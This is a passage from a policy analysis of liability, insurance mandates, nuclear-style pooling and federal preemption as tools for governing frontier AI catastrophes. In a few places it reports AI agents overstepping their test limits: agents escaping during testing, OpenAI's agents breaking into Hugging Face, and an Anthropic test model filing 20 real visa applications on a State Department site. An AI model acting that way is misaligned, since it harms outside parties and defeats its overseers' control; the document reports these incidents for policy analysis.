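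The comparison is a good one. Owners didn't choose between the two systems, since any who could use a subsidised state fund did so, and Michigan had expected more leaks than its neighbours. Owners probably weren't hiding leaks, because failing to report a suspected one risked a penalty of $11,000 a day. A second study of tanks, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther's *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), concludes that insurance can work where fines and safety mandates don't, because small firms escape the fines by going bankrupt and ignore the mandates.

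But an insurer can learn most of what it needs to know about a tank from its age and material. Thousands of tanks leak every year, so the insurer soon finds out whether its prices are right. Nobody has a comparable way to inspect a frontier model, and it would be too late for an insurer to adjust its prices after several AI catastrophes.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. Insurers have priced it well overall. Their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, was 32.4% in 2017, below their usual target of 40–60%, even though the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion that year. Trout reports that even among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies between 2015 and 2017, only the worst performers paid out more than they took in, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

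This record shows that insurers can stay solvent, not that they make their customers safer. Critics whom Trout cites argue that cyber insurers struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one, and rely on crude signs such as size and industry. They also found that insurers sometimes hire lawyers who hide damaging information after a breach. However, some insurers refuse to cover companies that protect their accounts only with passwords. Most cyber policies have small limits or exclude the worst events, so they offer little guidance on pricing a catastrophe.

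### What AI developers can buy

In 2025 AI developers mostly relied on insurance policies that insurers had written for other technology. A technology errors and omissions policy might pay if an AI agent put a bug in a customer's code. A general liability policy might pay if a model inside a physical product injured someone. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most of the harm seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims, because courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the policyholder's favour.

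Insurers responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialist policies have begun to cover some of these risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for companies whose AI tools perform badly. Such policies suit a business whose chatbot misleads its customers, but they provide far too little cover for a frontier developer.

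Developers have almost no insurance for the disasters that strict liability is mainly about. Trout considers it almost certain that their existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would probably apply to the blackout in the earlier example. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error, however many people sue. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 1.5% of a $20 billion disaster.

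The same report said that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. Trout expects the largest technology groups to use captives to meet any mandate if the law allows it. A captive adds nothing to the incentive to take care, and it brings in no outsider to examine the model. If the $100 billion developer moves $10 billion into a captive, the group still has $100 billion to lose, and the precaution is still worth $500 million.

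Uncertainty about the law makes insurers more reluctant. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful its developer must be. An insurer can't price a policy without some idea of both. The American market for liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Trout concludes from research on that episode that insurers need law that changes slowly and predictably. A strict liability statute would increase the claims insurers pay, but it could make them more willing to offer cover by making the law clearer.

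### When an insurer could act as a regulator

Trout argues that an insurer can do more than charge for risk. It can inspect a developer, pay for safety research, and refuse cover until the developer changes its practices. If the law forbids release without cover, a refusal would stop the release. Trout's 2025 article sets out the conditions under which insurers are likely to use this power well:

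- **Few companies and few risks.** Only the developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes.
- **Large policies.** Each would cover at least about $2 billion, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or critical infrastructure. An insurer with that much to lose can't afford to wait for claims before it studies the risk.
- **An independent and solvent insurer.** The law would bar captives and require a high rating for financial strength.
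- **A single specialised insurer.** It could employ its own AI experts, and competitors couldn't copy its safety work and undercut it.
- **Clear and preferably strict liability.** An insurer would then save more by preventing harm than by helping its customers win in court.

Strict liability is particularly important when one insurer covers the whole industry. Under negligence, that insurer has a reason to keep standards low. If it funded research that led to a safer practice, courts might begin to expect that practice, and customers that hadn't adopted it would be easier to sue. Under strict liability, the safer practice would only reduce claims.

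Trout contrasts this with a mandate that covers many businesses and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for the new customers, set prices by guesswork and wait to see what claims came in. They would have little reason to study any one customer closely, because their policies would be spread over so many small ones.

Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so larger policies would need government intervention. The government could encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies offer the cover jointly if the developers did not. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses because any money they save goes back to their members. An AI mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the people able to judge a model.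 But its members would be the companies it was supposed to restrain. If they all wanted to release models quickly, they might prefer a lenient insurer, and the main safeguard against this would be the requirement that the insurer have a high financial rating.

Trout doubts that insurance would do much by putting more money at stake. A $20 billion liability would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, though Trout thought in 2025 that it could bankrupt many start-ups. Trout also does not expect that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. Trout thinks the race for customers, overconfidence, and the temptation to leave safety research to others distort developers' decisions more than having too little money at stake does. This is an intuition. If it is right, a $50 million discount on a premium would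 not change developers' behaviour much either, and most of the benefit of insurance would have to come from inspections and the power to refuse cover.

Insurers have coped with dangers they recognised but couldn't measure exactly, such as nuclear accidents, but dangers they hadn't thought about have ruined some of them. Affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout would therefore require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. Insurers also do worse with crime than with accidents, because criminals change their methods, so insurers could probably do more about AI agents that escape during testing than about terrorists who misuse a chatbot.

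A mandate should also set how long the cover must last. Many policies pay only for claims that victims make while the policy is in force. If a developer published a model's weights and then let its policy lapse, no insurer would cover a claim from someone harmed three years later. A law that holds developers liable for harm from published weights for five years should make them pay for five years of cover at release.

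### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when no company would cover a power plant. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a scheme that works in stages. Trout recommended the Act as a model for AI in a 2024 paper.

First, it channels liability to the company that runs the reactor. Even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator's cover pays the victims. Suppliers don't need separate policies against the same accident, so the limited capital that insurers will risk can provide more cover. In the most serious accidents, the operator also gives up the defence that it wasn't at fault.

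Second, each operator buys primary cover, currently $500 million per site, from American Nuclear Insurers. This pool of insurance companies employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

Third, if the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in annual instalments. With around 95 reactors, the total is up to roughly $16 billion. No accident has yet required this money. The claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 were well within the primary cover.

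Fourth, liability ends there. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the industry would owe about $16 billion, and Congress would decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest.

The cap amounts to a subsidy, and estimates of its value differ widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Two other economists later corrected an error in their method and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. Nuclear engineers had already studied reactors for decades when these estimates were made, so estimates for frontier AI would probably differ even more.

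### Which parts would suit AI

The shared payments are the most useful part to copy, because they don't depend on insurers' capital. But frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers formed a pool, each would have to promise $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, or $40 billion to reach $200 billion.

The order in which the money is spent matters more than the total, and the pool should pay only after the responsible developer has paid everything it has. Suppose the five developers instead split the cost of every disaster equally. A developer that caused $20 billion of damage would pay only $4 billion. The precaution that was worth $100 million to that developer would then be worth $20 million, so it would no longer spend $80 million to take it.

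That order of payment gives rivals in the pool a reason to watch one another. In the $1 trillion example, the developer that causes the disaster loses its $100 billion, and the other four pay $40 billion each. The precaution that halves the chance of disaster is then worth $500 million to that developer and another $200 million to each of the other four. Together the four would save an expected $800 million, so they would have good reason to insist on it.

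Nuclear companies have done something like this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost their job. But a utility doesn't usually lose customers by showing its plant to another utility. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would need an inspector they all trusted with their secrets.

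The pool could also fail when victims needed it. After a $1 trillion disaster, governments might halt frontier AI, and the four other developers could lose most of their value in the same week they each received a $40 billion bill. Power companies, by contrast, can go on selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. A law could require AI developers to keep part of the promised money in safe assets outside the industry, though they would give up the returns they could otherwise have earned on it.

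Channelling liability to the developer works well when an agent escapes from the developer's test, because the developer is the obvious party to insure and exempting everyone else loses little. But a customer that carelessly fine-tunes a model should not be exempt, so the developer's insurer should be able to recover money from that customer.

A cap at the nuclear level would be a mistake. If a developer with $100 billion could never owe more than $16 billion, the precaution against the $1 trillion disaster would be worth $80 million to it instead of $500 million. For a developer with $1 billion, the same cap with compulsory cover for the full $16 billion would raise the value from $5 million to $80 million. A cap does little harm if it is well above what the company owns, which is one reason Trout wants it at about $200 billion. Insurers need a limit on what they can owe, but a policy limit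 provides that without limiting what the developer owes.

### Government as the last insurer

Only a government could pay for losses above the limits of private insurance and any pool. Trout suggests that it sell developers cover for these losses, at a price that reflects the risk of each model.

In the $1 trillion example, the developer's own assets and its $10 billion policy cover the first $110 billion. A government policy for the remaining $890 billion would cost $8.9 billion at a 1% chance of disaster and $4.45 billion at 0.5%. The precaution would save the developer $4.45 billion on the government premium, $50 million on the private premium and $500 million in expected losses of its own assets. The total saving of $5 billion equals the precaution's value to society.

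The government's premium would act like the tax on risk that Weil considers unsuitable for AI, and setting it would require the same uncertain estimate of the danger. Unlike the tax, the premium would give victims a right to payment. This matters because the government would face great pressure to help them anyway. If developers expect taxpayers to pay for a disaster, it is better to charge the developers beforehand. If a disaster left nobody to compensate, the premium would be only a tax, as Trout acknowledges.

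Even after taking the precaution, the developer would face $5 billion in premiums and expected losses. Like strict liability, a correct premium could therefore stop some valuable releases when most of their benefits go to outsiders.

Governments tend to set such prices badly. Since 2002 the federal government has promised to share insurers' losses from terrorism without charging them in advance. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Michigan's fund for leaking tanks had the same defect. A legislature under pressure from AI companies might well sell $890 billion of cover for a token fee, which would give developers a government guarantee but no added reason to be careful.

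Trout thinks prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help a government set the price, but considers them far from ready. For now, officials could use a cruder scale, sorting models into a few classes by their results on tests of dangerous abilities and charging each class ten times as much as the one below. The prices would often be wrong by a factor of three or more, but a developer that could move its model down a class would cut its premium by 90%, a saving that a flat fee would not offer.

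## Dividing the work between courts and regulators

If officials could sort models by danger to price insurance, they could use the same tests to set safety rules. Safety rules apply before anyone gets hurt, and they bind even companies that couldn't pay damages. Liability applies after the harm and lets the company choose its own precautions. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

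### Shavell's tests applied to frontier AI

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Frontier developers know far more than any government about how they train their models, which is a reason to let them choose the precautions. It is less clear whether developers or governments can better judge the size of the danger. A security agency may know more than a developer about which terrorist groups want a biological weapon, and an office that collected incident reports from every company could see patterns that no single company would notice.

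Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release a model may be those that underestimate its risk. Suppose five developers could each release an equally dangerous model, and their estimates of the chance of disaster range from 0.1% to 2%. The developer with the 0.1% estimate will probably release first, and the threat of damages deters it least. A safety rule would bind that developer regardless of its estimate.

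A company may be unable to pay for a large enough disaster, but a regulator can demand the same precaution from rich and poor companies. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can even make a company more reckless once it has caused a disaster. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and victims are certain to win a $150 billion lawsuit against it. If it does nothing more, its owners lose everything. A new model with a 10% chance of earning $80 billion would give them a 10% chance of keeping $30 billion. They would want to release it even if it did terrible harm the other 90% of the time, but a regulator could forbid the release.

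Companies escape lawsuits when victims don't know who harmed them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that liability uses what victims know, so it works well when they can easily see how the harm happened. It works badly when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, because the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

For other harms, nobody has a realistic claim. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories use them to catch up, and OpenAI rushes out a system in response that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for those injuries. This test therefore favours rules for scattered or indirect harms. The result for catastrophes is unclear because it depends on whether investigators can trace the model, which may depend on rules requiring developers to keep logs.

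Running costs don't strongly favor courts or regulators either. Lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator needs staff every year. But Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit costs another dollar or more in legal fees and people's time. The ratio would probably be lower after one enormous disaster, since thousands of claimants could rely on the same evidence. A regulator that supervised a handful of developers would also be cheap compared with the possible harm. At $500 million a year, it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points.

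### Why a mixture usually works better

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modeled how courts and regulators could work together. A company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h, and the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimizes x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y), so it spends too little on care whenever victims might not sue or the harm exceeds its assets. The regulator can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

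Suppose two developers with $100 billion each are each about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. One model would do $10 billion of damage and the other $90 billion, but only the developers know which is which. Basic testing costs $15 million and cuts the chance to 0.8%, while thorough testing costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.4%. Both developers are strictly liable, but victims sue successfully only 60% of the time. The table shows what each developer does and the resulting cost to society, counting both testing and expected harm.

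| Policy | $10 billion model | $90 billion model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No testing: $100 million | Thorough testing: $560 million | $660 million |
| Thorough testing required, no liability | Thorough testing: $240 million | Thorough testing: $560 million | $800 million |
| Basic testing required, plus liability | Basic testing: $95 million | Thorough testing: $560 million | $655 million |

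With liability alone, the first developer skips the basic testing because it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $12 million. With regulation alone, the best policy is to require thorough testing of both models, although this wastes money on the less dangerous one. With both, the regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of damages leads the developer of the more dangerous model to exceed it.

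Combining liability with required basic testing stops helping if the developers have too few assets. If each had only $10 billion, neither would do more than the required testing, and the total cost would be $830 million. The regulator should then require thorough testing, and liability would add nothing. Liability alone is best only if companies can pay for all the harm they might do and victims always sue.

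For frontier AI, this suggests relying mainly on safety rules for disasters that no developer could pay for, and on liability plus modest safety rules for disasters that a developer could pay for. In practice, the same model may call for both approaches, because it could cause either a $20 billion blackout or a $10 trillion pandemic.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, with other policies covering what it misses. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until the United States has proper safety rules, and as a useful supplement after that.

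Weil's main objection to regulation is that officials don't know enough. They can require established safety practices, but a developer that expects to pay for harm would probably adopt those anyway. To go further, officials would have to estimate the danger and each rule's costs and benefits before the model had failed, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. A regulator also can't easily order a company to invent new precautions.

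Van der Merwe and colleagues accept part of this. They think courts can adapt to new technology more easily than a regulator that has to keep rewriting its rules, and that companies would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But they worry that tort law develops too slowly. A claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. Most cases settle first, so judges rarely get to say what the law requires. By the time a court had ruled on one model, its developer could have released many more.

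Weil replies that companies respond to the damages they expect, not only the damages they have already paid. A legislature could state the liability rules in advance, so nobody would have to wait for judges to develop them. This is a good answer to legal uncertainty, but it doesn't help when a developer misjudges the danger. Weil proposes compulsory insurance for that problem and concedes that it is partly a form of regulation.

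Weil also sees a case for some direct rules. Developers may need government help to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers, and published weights may need rules of their own. American liability law also has limited reach abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

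Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the article that treats tort law as a gap-filler, has since become more worried. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed safety rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. The 2026 article says they are now emerging and that rules set in advance are "urgently required". The main concern it raises is that liability discourages developers from investigating their own risks, which society depends heavily on them to do.

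Ramakrishnan considers several ways to repair liability law:

- A developer that injured someone would owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators.
- After a catastrophe, officers and directors would be personally liable if the company had no independent evaluators.
- They could also be liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

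All of these depend on a successful lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough. The law would also have to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give outsiders the power to check that they did.

Weil's objection is strongest against rules that tell a developer how to make a model safe. Officials need to know much less to require tests for dangerous abilities, secure logs and access for outside investigators, because these requirements are meant to find out how large the danger is. The requirements would also produce evidence for the lawsuits that Weil wants. A legislature could therefore adopt them without deciding whether to rely mainly on liability or regulation.

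### What compliance should buy

The law has to specify whether following the safety rules helps a developer in court if a disaster happens anyway. Suppose a regulator requires the precaution that halves the 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster. The developer also knows of a second precaution that the regulator has never heard of. It costs $25 million and would cut the remaining chance from 0.5% to 0.2%, preventing an average of $60 million of harm.

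Under strict liability, compliance is no defence, so the developer takes the second precaution to save $60 million in expected damages. If compliance brings complete immunity, the precaution saves the developer nothing, so the developer skips it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such immunity could freeze safety practices while people still know little about AI safety.

Negligence law normally treats compliance with regulation as evidence of care but not as proof. The developer's choice then depends on how it expects a jury to rule. If the second precaution would certainly protect it from liability, the developer will pay for that precaution when it thinks its chance of losing in court without it is above 25%.

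Voluntary standards can matter in the same way. Kierans and colleagues argue that guidance such as the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could already carry legal weight, because courts consider what was reasonable, not just what was common. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training, which NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026. Victims' lawyers could argue that a developer that ignored these practices acted unreasonably.

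There is still a case for giving compliant companies some protection. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from innovating. This is a particular loss when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company. They conclude that compliance should rule out lawsuits in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

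Halving a compliant developer's damages would preserve much of its incentive to take precautions. The second precaution would save it $30 million, so it would still spend the $25 million. If the release would earn $60 million before that expense and any damages, the developer would lose $5 million on average under full damages and hold the model back. Under half damages, it would make $15 million on average and release the model. The release would be a good result if outsiders gain substantially from the model, and a slightly bad one if they don't.

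Two bills from 2025 offered developers more protection than this. Under California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. The original version gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient because they needed developers' business, though the attorney general could have withdrawn their approval. The bill stalled in a state senate committee that year.

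Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act would have protected developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used AI in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer had to publish information about how its model worked and where it failed. Reckless developers would have remained liable. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

The RISE Act would have protected developers in return for disclosure without requiring their models to be safe, so a developer could have qualified by honestly describing a poor model. That may be defensible when a doctor can read the description and decide whether to rely on the model. It makes little sense for a pandemic or a blackout, whose victims never chose the model. The Illinois bill of February 2026 has this defect because it also offers protection in return for disclosure, even for catastrophic harm.

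### The administration's reliance on existing law

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the Trump administration's preference for existing liability law over new safety rules, telling Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc). Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent also refused to give AI companies a liability shield and held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wants product liability rather than a system of government approval to discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

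Bessent's principle sounds like strict liability, but American law mostly requires proof of carelessness. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell those models to do. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

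So if the administration wants creators to pay, it needs Congress to change the law. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would serve that aim better than existing law because, according to Stanciuc, it would apply even to developers that took reasonable care.

The administration has also begun to make demands of developers. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences for developers that failed to comply. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

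*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, says the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That could make companies less afraid of government penalties, but it would not by itself protect them from victims' lawsuits, Ramakrishnan's main worry.

### How Congress could remove state liability

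Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress can preempt it, meaning override it with federal law, without putting anything in its place. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barred a patient's state-law claims over a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. The statute gave patients no federal right to damages instead.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. One supporter of the moratorium, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, feared that dozens of different state liability laws would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil replied that the moratorium would end state accountability without putting anything in its place. He also argued that strict liability avoids the problem of conflicting state rules, because it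 doesn't tell companies which precautions to take. States could still disagree, though, about which companies must pay, for which disasters and how much.

In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte made a narrower proposal. Their draft Great American AI Act would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum.

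Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because it applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI. A state law based on the ARCH Act would be in much more danger, because it declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A court might save the part that covers released models by treating it as a law on deployment. It would be harder to save the part that covers internal testing, which would apply to incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

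The draft would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day on developers that broke its safety requirements. But a developer that met every requirement would face no such penalty, even if its model caused a $20 billion disaster. Victims who had lost their strict liability claim would have to prove negligence. A state could pass a new law after the three-year limit expired, but that law would not necessarily cover earlier disasters.

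Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that preserves state claims for damages, or by creating a federal claim in the same law. Trahan's CLAIM Act could provide the federal claim, but it is a separate draft, so Congress could pass the preemption without it.

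## Whether the burden favours large companies

Kevin Frazier worries that state liability laws would hurt smaller developers, mainly because of the cost of keeping up with the law. A large company can pay lawyers to track the law in dozens of states, but a start-up may not be able to. He also doubts that judges and state officials know enough about AI to apply such laws consistently, which would make the lawyers' advice less reliable. Weil replies that strict liability prescribes no precautions and that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state.

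This is a good answer about compliance. But developers also have to pay for lawsuits, insurance and judgments, and some of these costs burden large companies more than small ones.

### The same model at two companies

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets and another with $1 billion could each release the same model. A lawsuit that costs $50 million to defend would take 0.05% of the larger developer's assets and 5% of the smaller one's. *Tort Costs for Small Businesses* (2023), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, estimates that small businesses bore $160 billion of the $347 billion that lawsuits and claims cost American businesses in 2021. The institute campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, and it defines small businesses as those with less than $10 million in yearly revenue, so its estimate is weak evidence about companies that train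 frontier models.

The larger developer could also survive a $2 billion judgment, which would cost it 2% of its assets but put the smaller developer out of business. Customers who expect to depend on a model for years may prefer the larger developer for that reason. They may also want the developer to promise to cover their losses. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that cloud companies routinely make such promises for low-risk uses, often setting aside their own money instead of buying insurance. The same promise is worth less from a company with $1 billion, because it could cover less of its customers' losses.

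But when the harm is large enough, the smaller developer has the advantage, because it can't lose more than it owns. In the earlier example of a $20 billion disaster, the larger developer spends $80 million to halve the 1% risk and expects to pay another $100 million in damages, so it expects the release to cost $180 million in total. The smaller developer skips the precaution and expects to lose $10 million (1% of the $1 billion it owns). If the model would earn either company $150 million, the larger one holds it back and the smaller one releases it without the precaution.

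This advantage begins once the harm exceeds $1 billion, which is also the ARCH Act's threshold for property damage. A law limited to catastrophes therefore starts to apply at the point where the smaller developer stops paying in full. If an accident does $10 million of damage, both developers pay everything they owe, and the larger one benefits because it can spread its legal costs.

An insurance mandate can reverse the smaller developer's advantage. Suppose that any developer with less than $10 billion must buy a $10 billion policy. If the premium only covers expected claims, it is $100 million, or 1% of the sum insured, and the smaller developer still has lower costs than the larger one. The advantage disappears if insurers charge more than about 1.7%. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested they would charge 6–10%.

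| Rule | Cost of release to the developer with $100 billion | Cost of release to the developer with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $180 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion policy at a fair price | $180 million | about $110 million |
| $10 billion policy at 6%, with no discount for care | $180 million | about $600 million |
| $20 billion policy at a fair price, with a discount for care | $180 million | $180 million |

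Only the last rule is neutral between large and small companies, and no insurer sells the policy it requires. Without that policy, a drafter has to choose which of two errors to risk. Strict liability alone lets an undercapitalised company release dangerous models cheaply, while a mandate to buy overpriced insurance can keep out a small company whose model is as safe as any other.

### Where dangerous work has gone

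If liability costs companies with few assets so little, dangerous work should move to them when liability rises. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards such as toxic substances at work, where disease appears long after exposure. By then a small company may have closed, so a large company can avoid paying damages by handing the dangerous task to a small one. They analysed data on where new small firms appeared and concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

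This striking number has two weaknesses. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study doesn't report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. And Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that small firms can multiply even if every company can pay for the harm it causes. If doubling a factory's output more than doubles the harm an accident would do, companies that have to pay for that harm do better with smaller factories, and new companies may enter to supply the rest of the market. The new firms would then be a sign that liability was working.

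In the United States, large oil companies carried a greater share of crude oil after liability for spills increased. Congress greatly expanded that liability after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, and many states made it unlimited. Shipowners and President Bush warned that small companies with few assets would replace the major oil companies. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, checked this prediction against government shipping records. The roughly 20 largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil that moved by water within the United States in 1989. Their share rose to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed above 60% through 1996.

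Brooks explains this by the chance that a court will make an oil company pay for its contractor's spill. A contractor with little to lose is less careful, so hiring one makes a spill more likely. In Brooks's numerical example, an accident does 1,000 units of damage and the contractor has only 500. The oil company gains by hiring the contractor as long as it has less than a 70% chance of having to cover the rest. If the damage doubles, that figure falls to about 57%. Greater liability can therefore make a company bring dangerous work back in-house, if it can't escape responsibility by contracting it out.

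The evidence from chemical spills is more mixed. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared American states before and after they adopted strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste. Under strict liability, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of the spills involving acids, ammonia and chlorine, but the rule made no difference for a group of industrial solvents. The spill records rarely identified the company, so the researchers inferred the role of small firms from the mix of businesses in each state. A later paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, allows for the possibility that spills lead states to adopt strict liability, and finds that the rule made spills rarer and less severe overall. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number didn't necessarily grow.

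Like work with toxic substances, frontier AI can do more harm than a small company could pay for, although most AI disasters would probably come to light much sooner than an occupational cancer. Training a frontier model also takes far more money than starting a small chemical business, which limits how many companies with few assets could do it. The oil study is a reason to look at the large companies behind a small developer. In Brooks's terms, a cloud company that owns much of a developer but stays out of its daily decisions would almost certainly not have to cover the developer's unpaid damages under the ARCH Act, so it has a good reason to leave the dangerous work to the developer.

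### When a supplier walks away

Small companies can also suffer from a lawsuit against someone else. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Its implants began to break apart, and in 1990 it went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

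DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and other large suppliers followed. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect on new inventions by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because those were the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline affected companies of every size. DuPont and the other polymer makers patented as much as before, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

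A frontier developer resembles DuPont in that it sells a general-purpose input to customers in many industries. If it earns $5 million a year from start-ups that write software for power stations but expects $20 million a year in liability from them, it will stop serving them. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the companies using the technology are small enough to go bankrupt.

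But DuPont could do little to make an implant safer, and it gave up almost no revenue by leaving the market. A frontier developer controls how its model behaves and earns its revenue by selling access to it, so it has more reason to fix a problem than to abandon a whole market. The implant study is therefore a better guide to small, risky niches than to AI start-ups in general. It also doesn't show that liability favours large companies over small ones, since large implant makers lost their suppliers too.

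Other research finds that liability can encourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s. At the average level of cost, liability raised the share of revenue that companies spent on research and development by 15%, presumably because safer designs had become more valuable. At very high levels, it reduced research. Because the study compared companies at one time, the result may instead reflect more inventive companies needing more insurance. The study also covered only large firms making ordinary products. Strict liability for AI catastrophes would probably impose costs at the very high end of the study's range, where liability reduced research.

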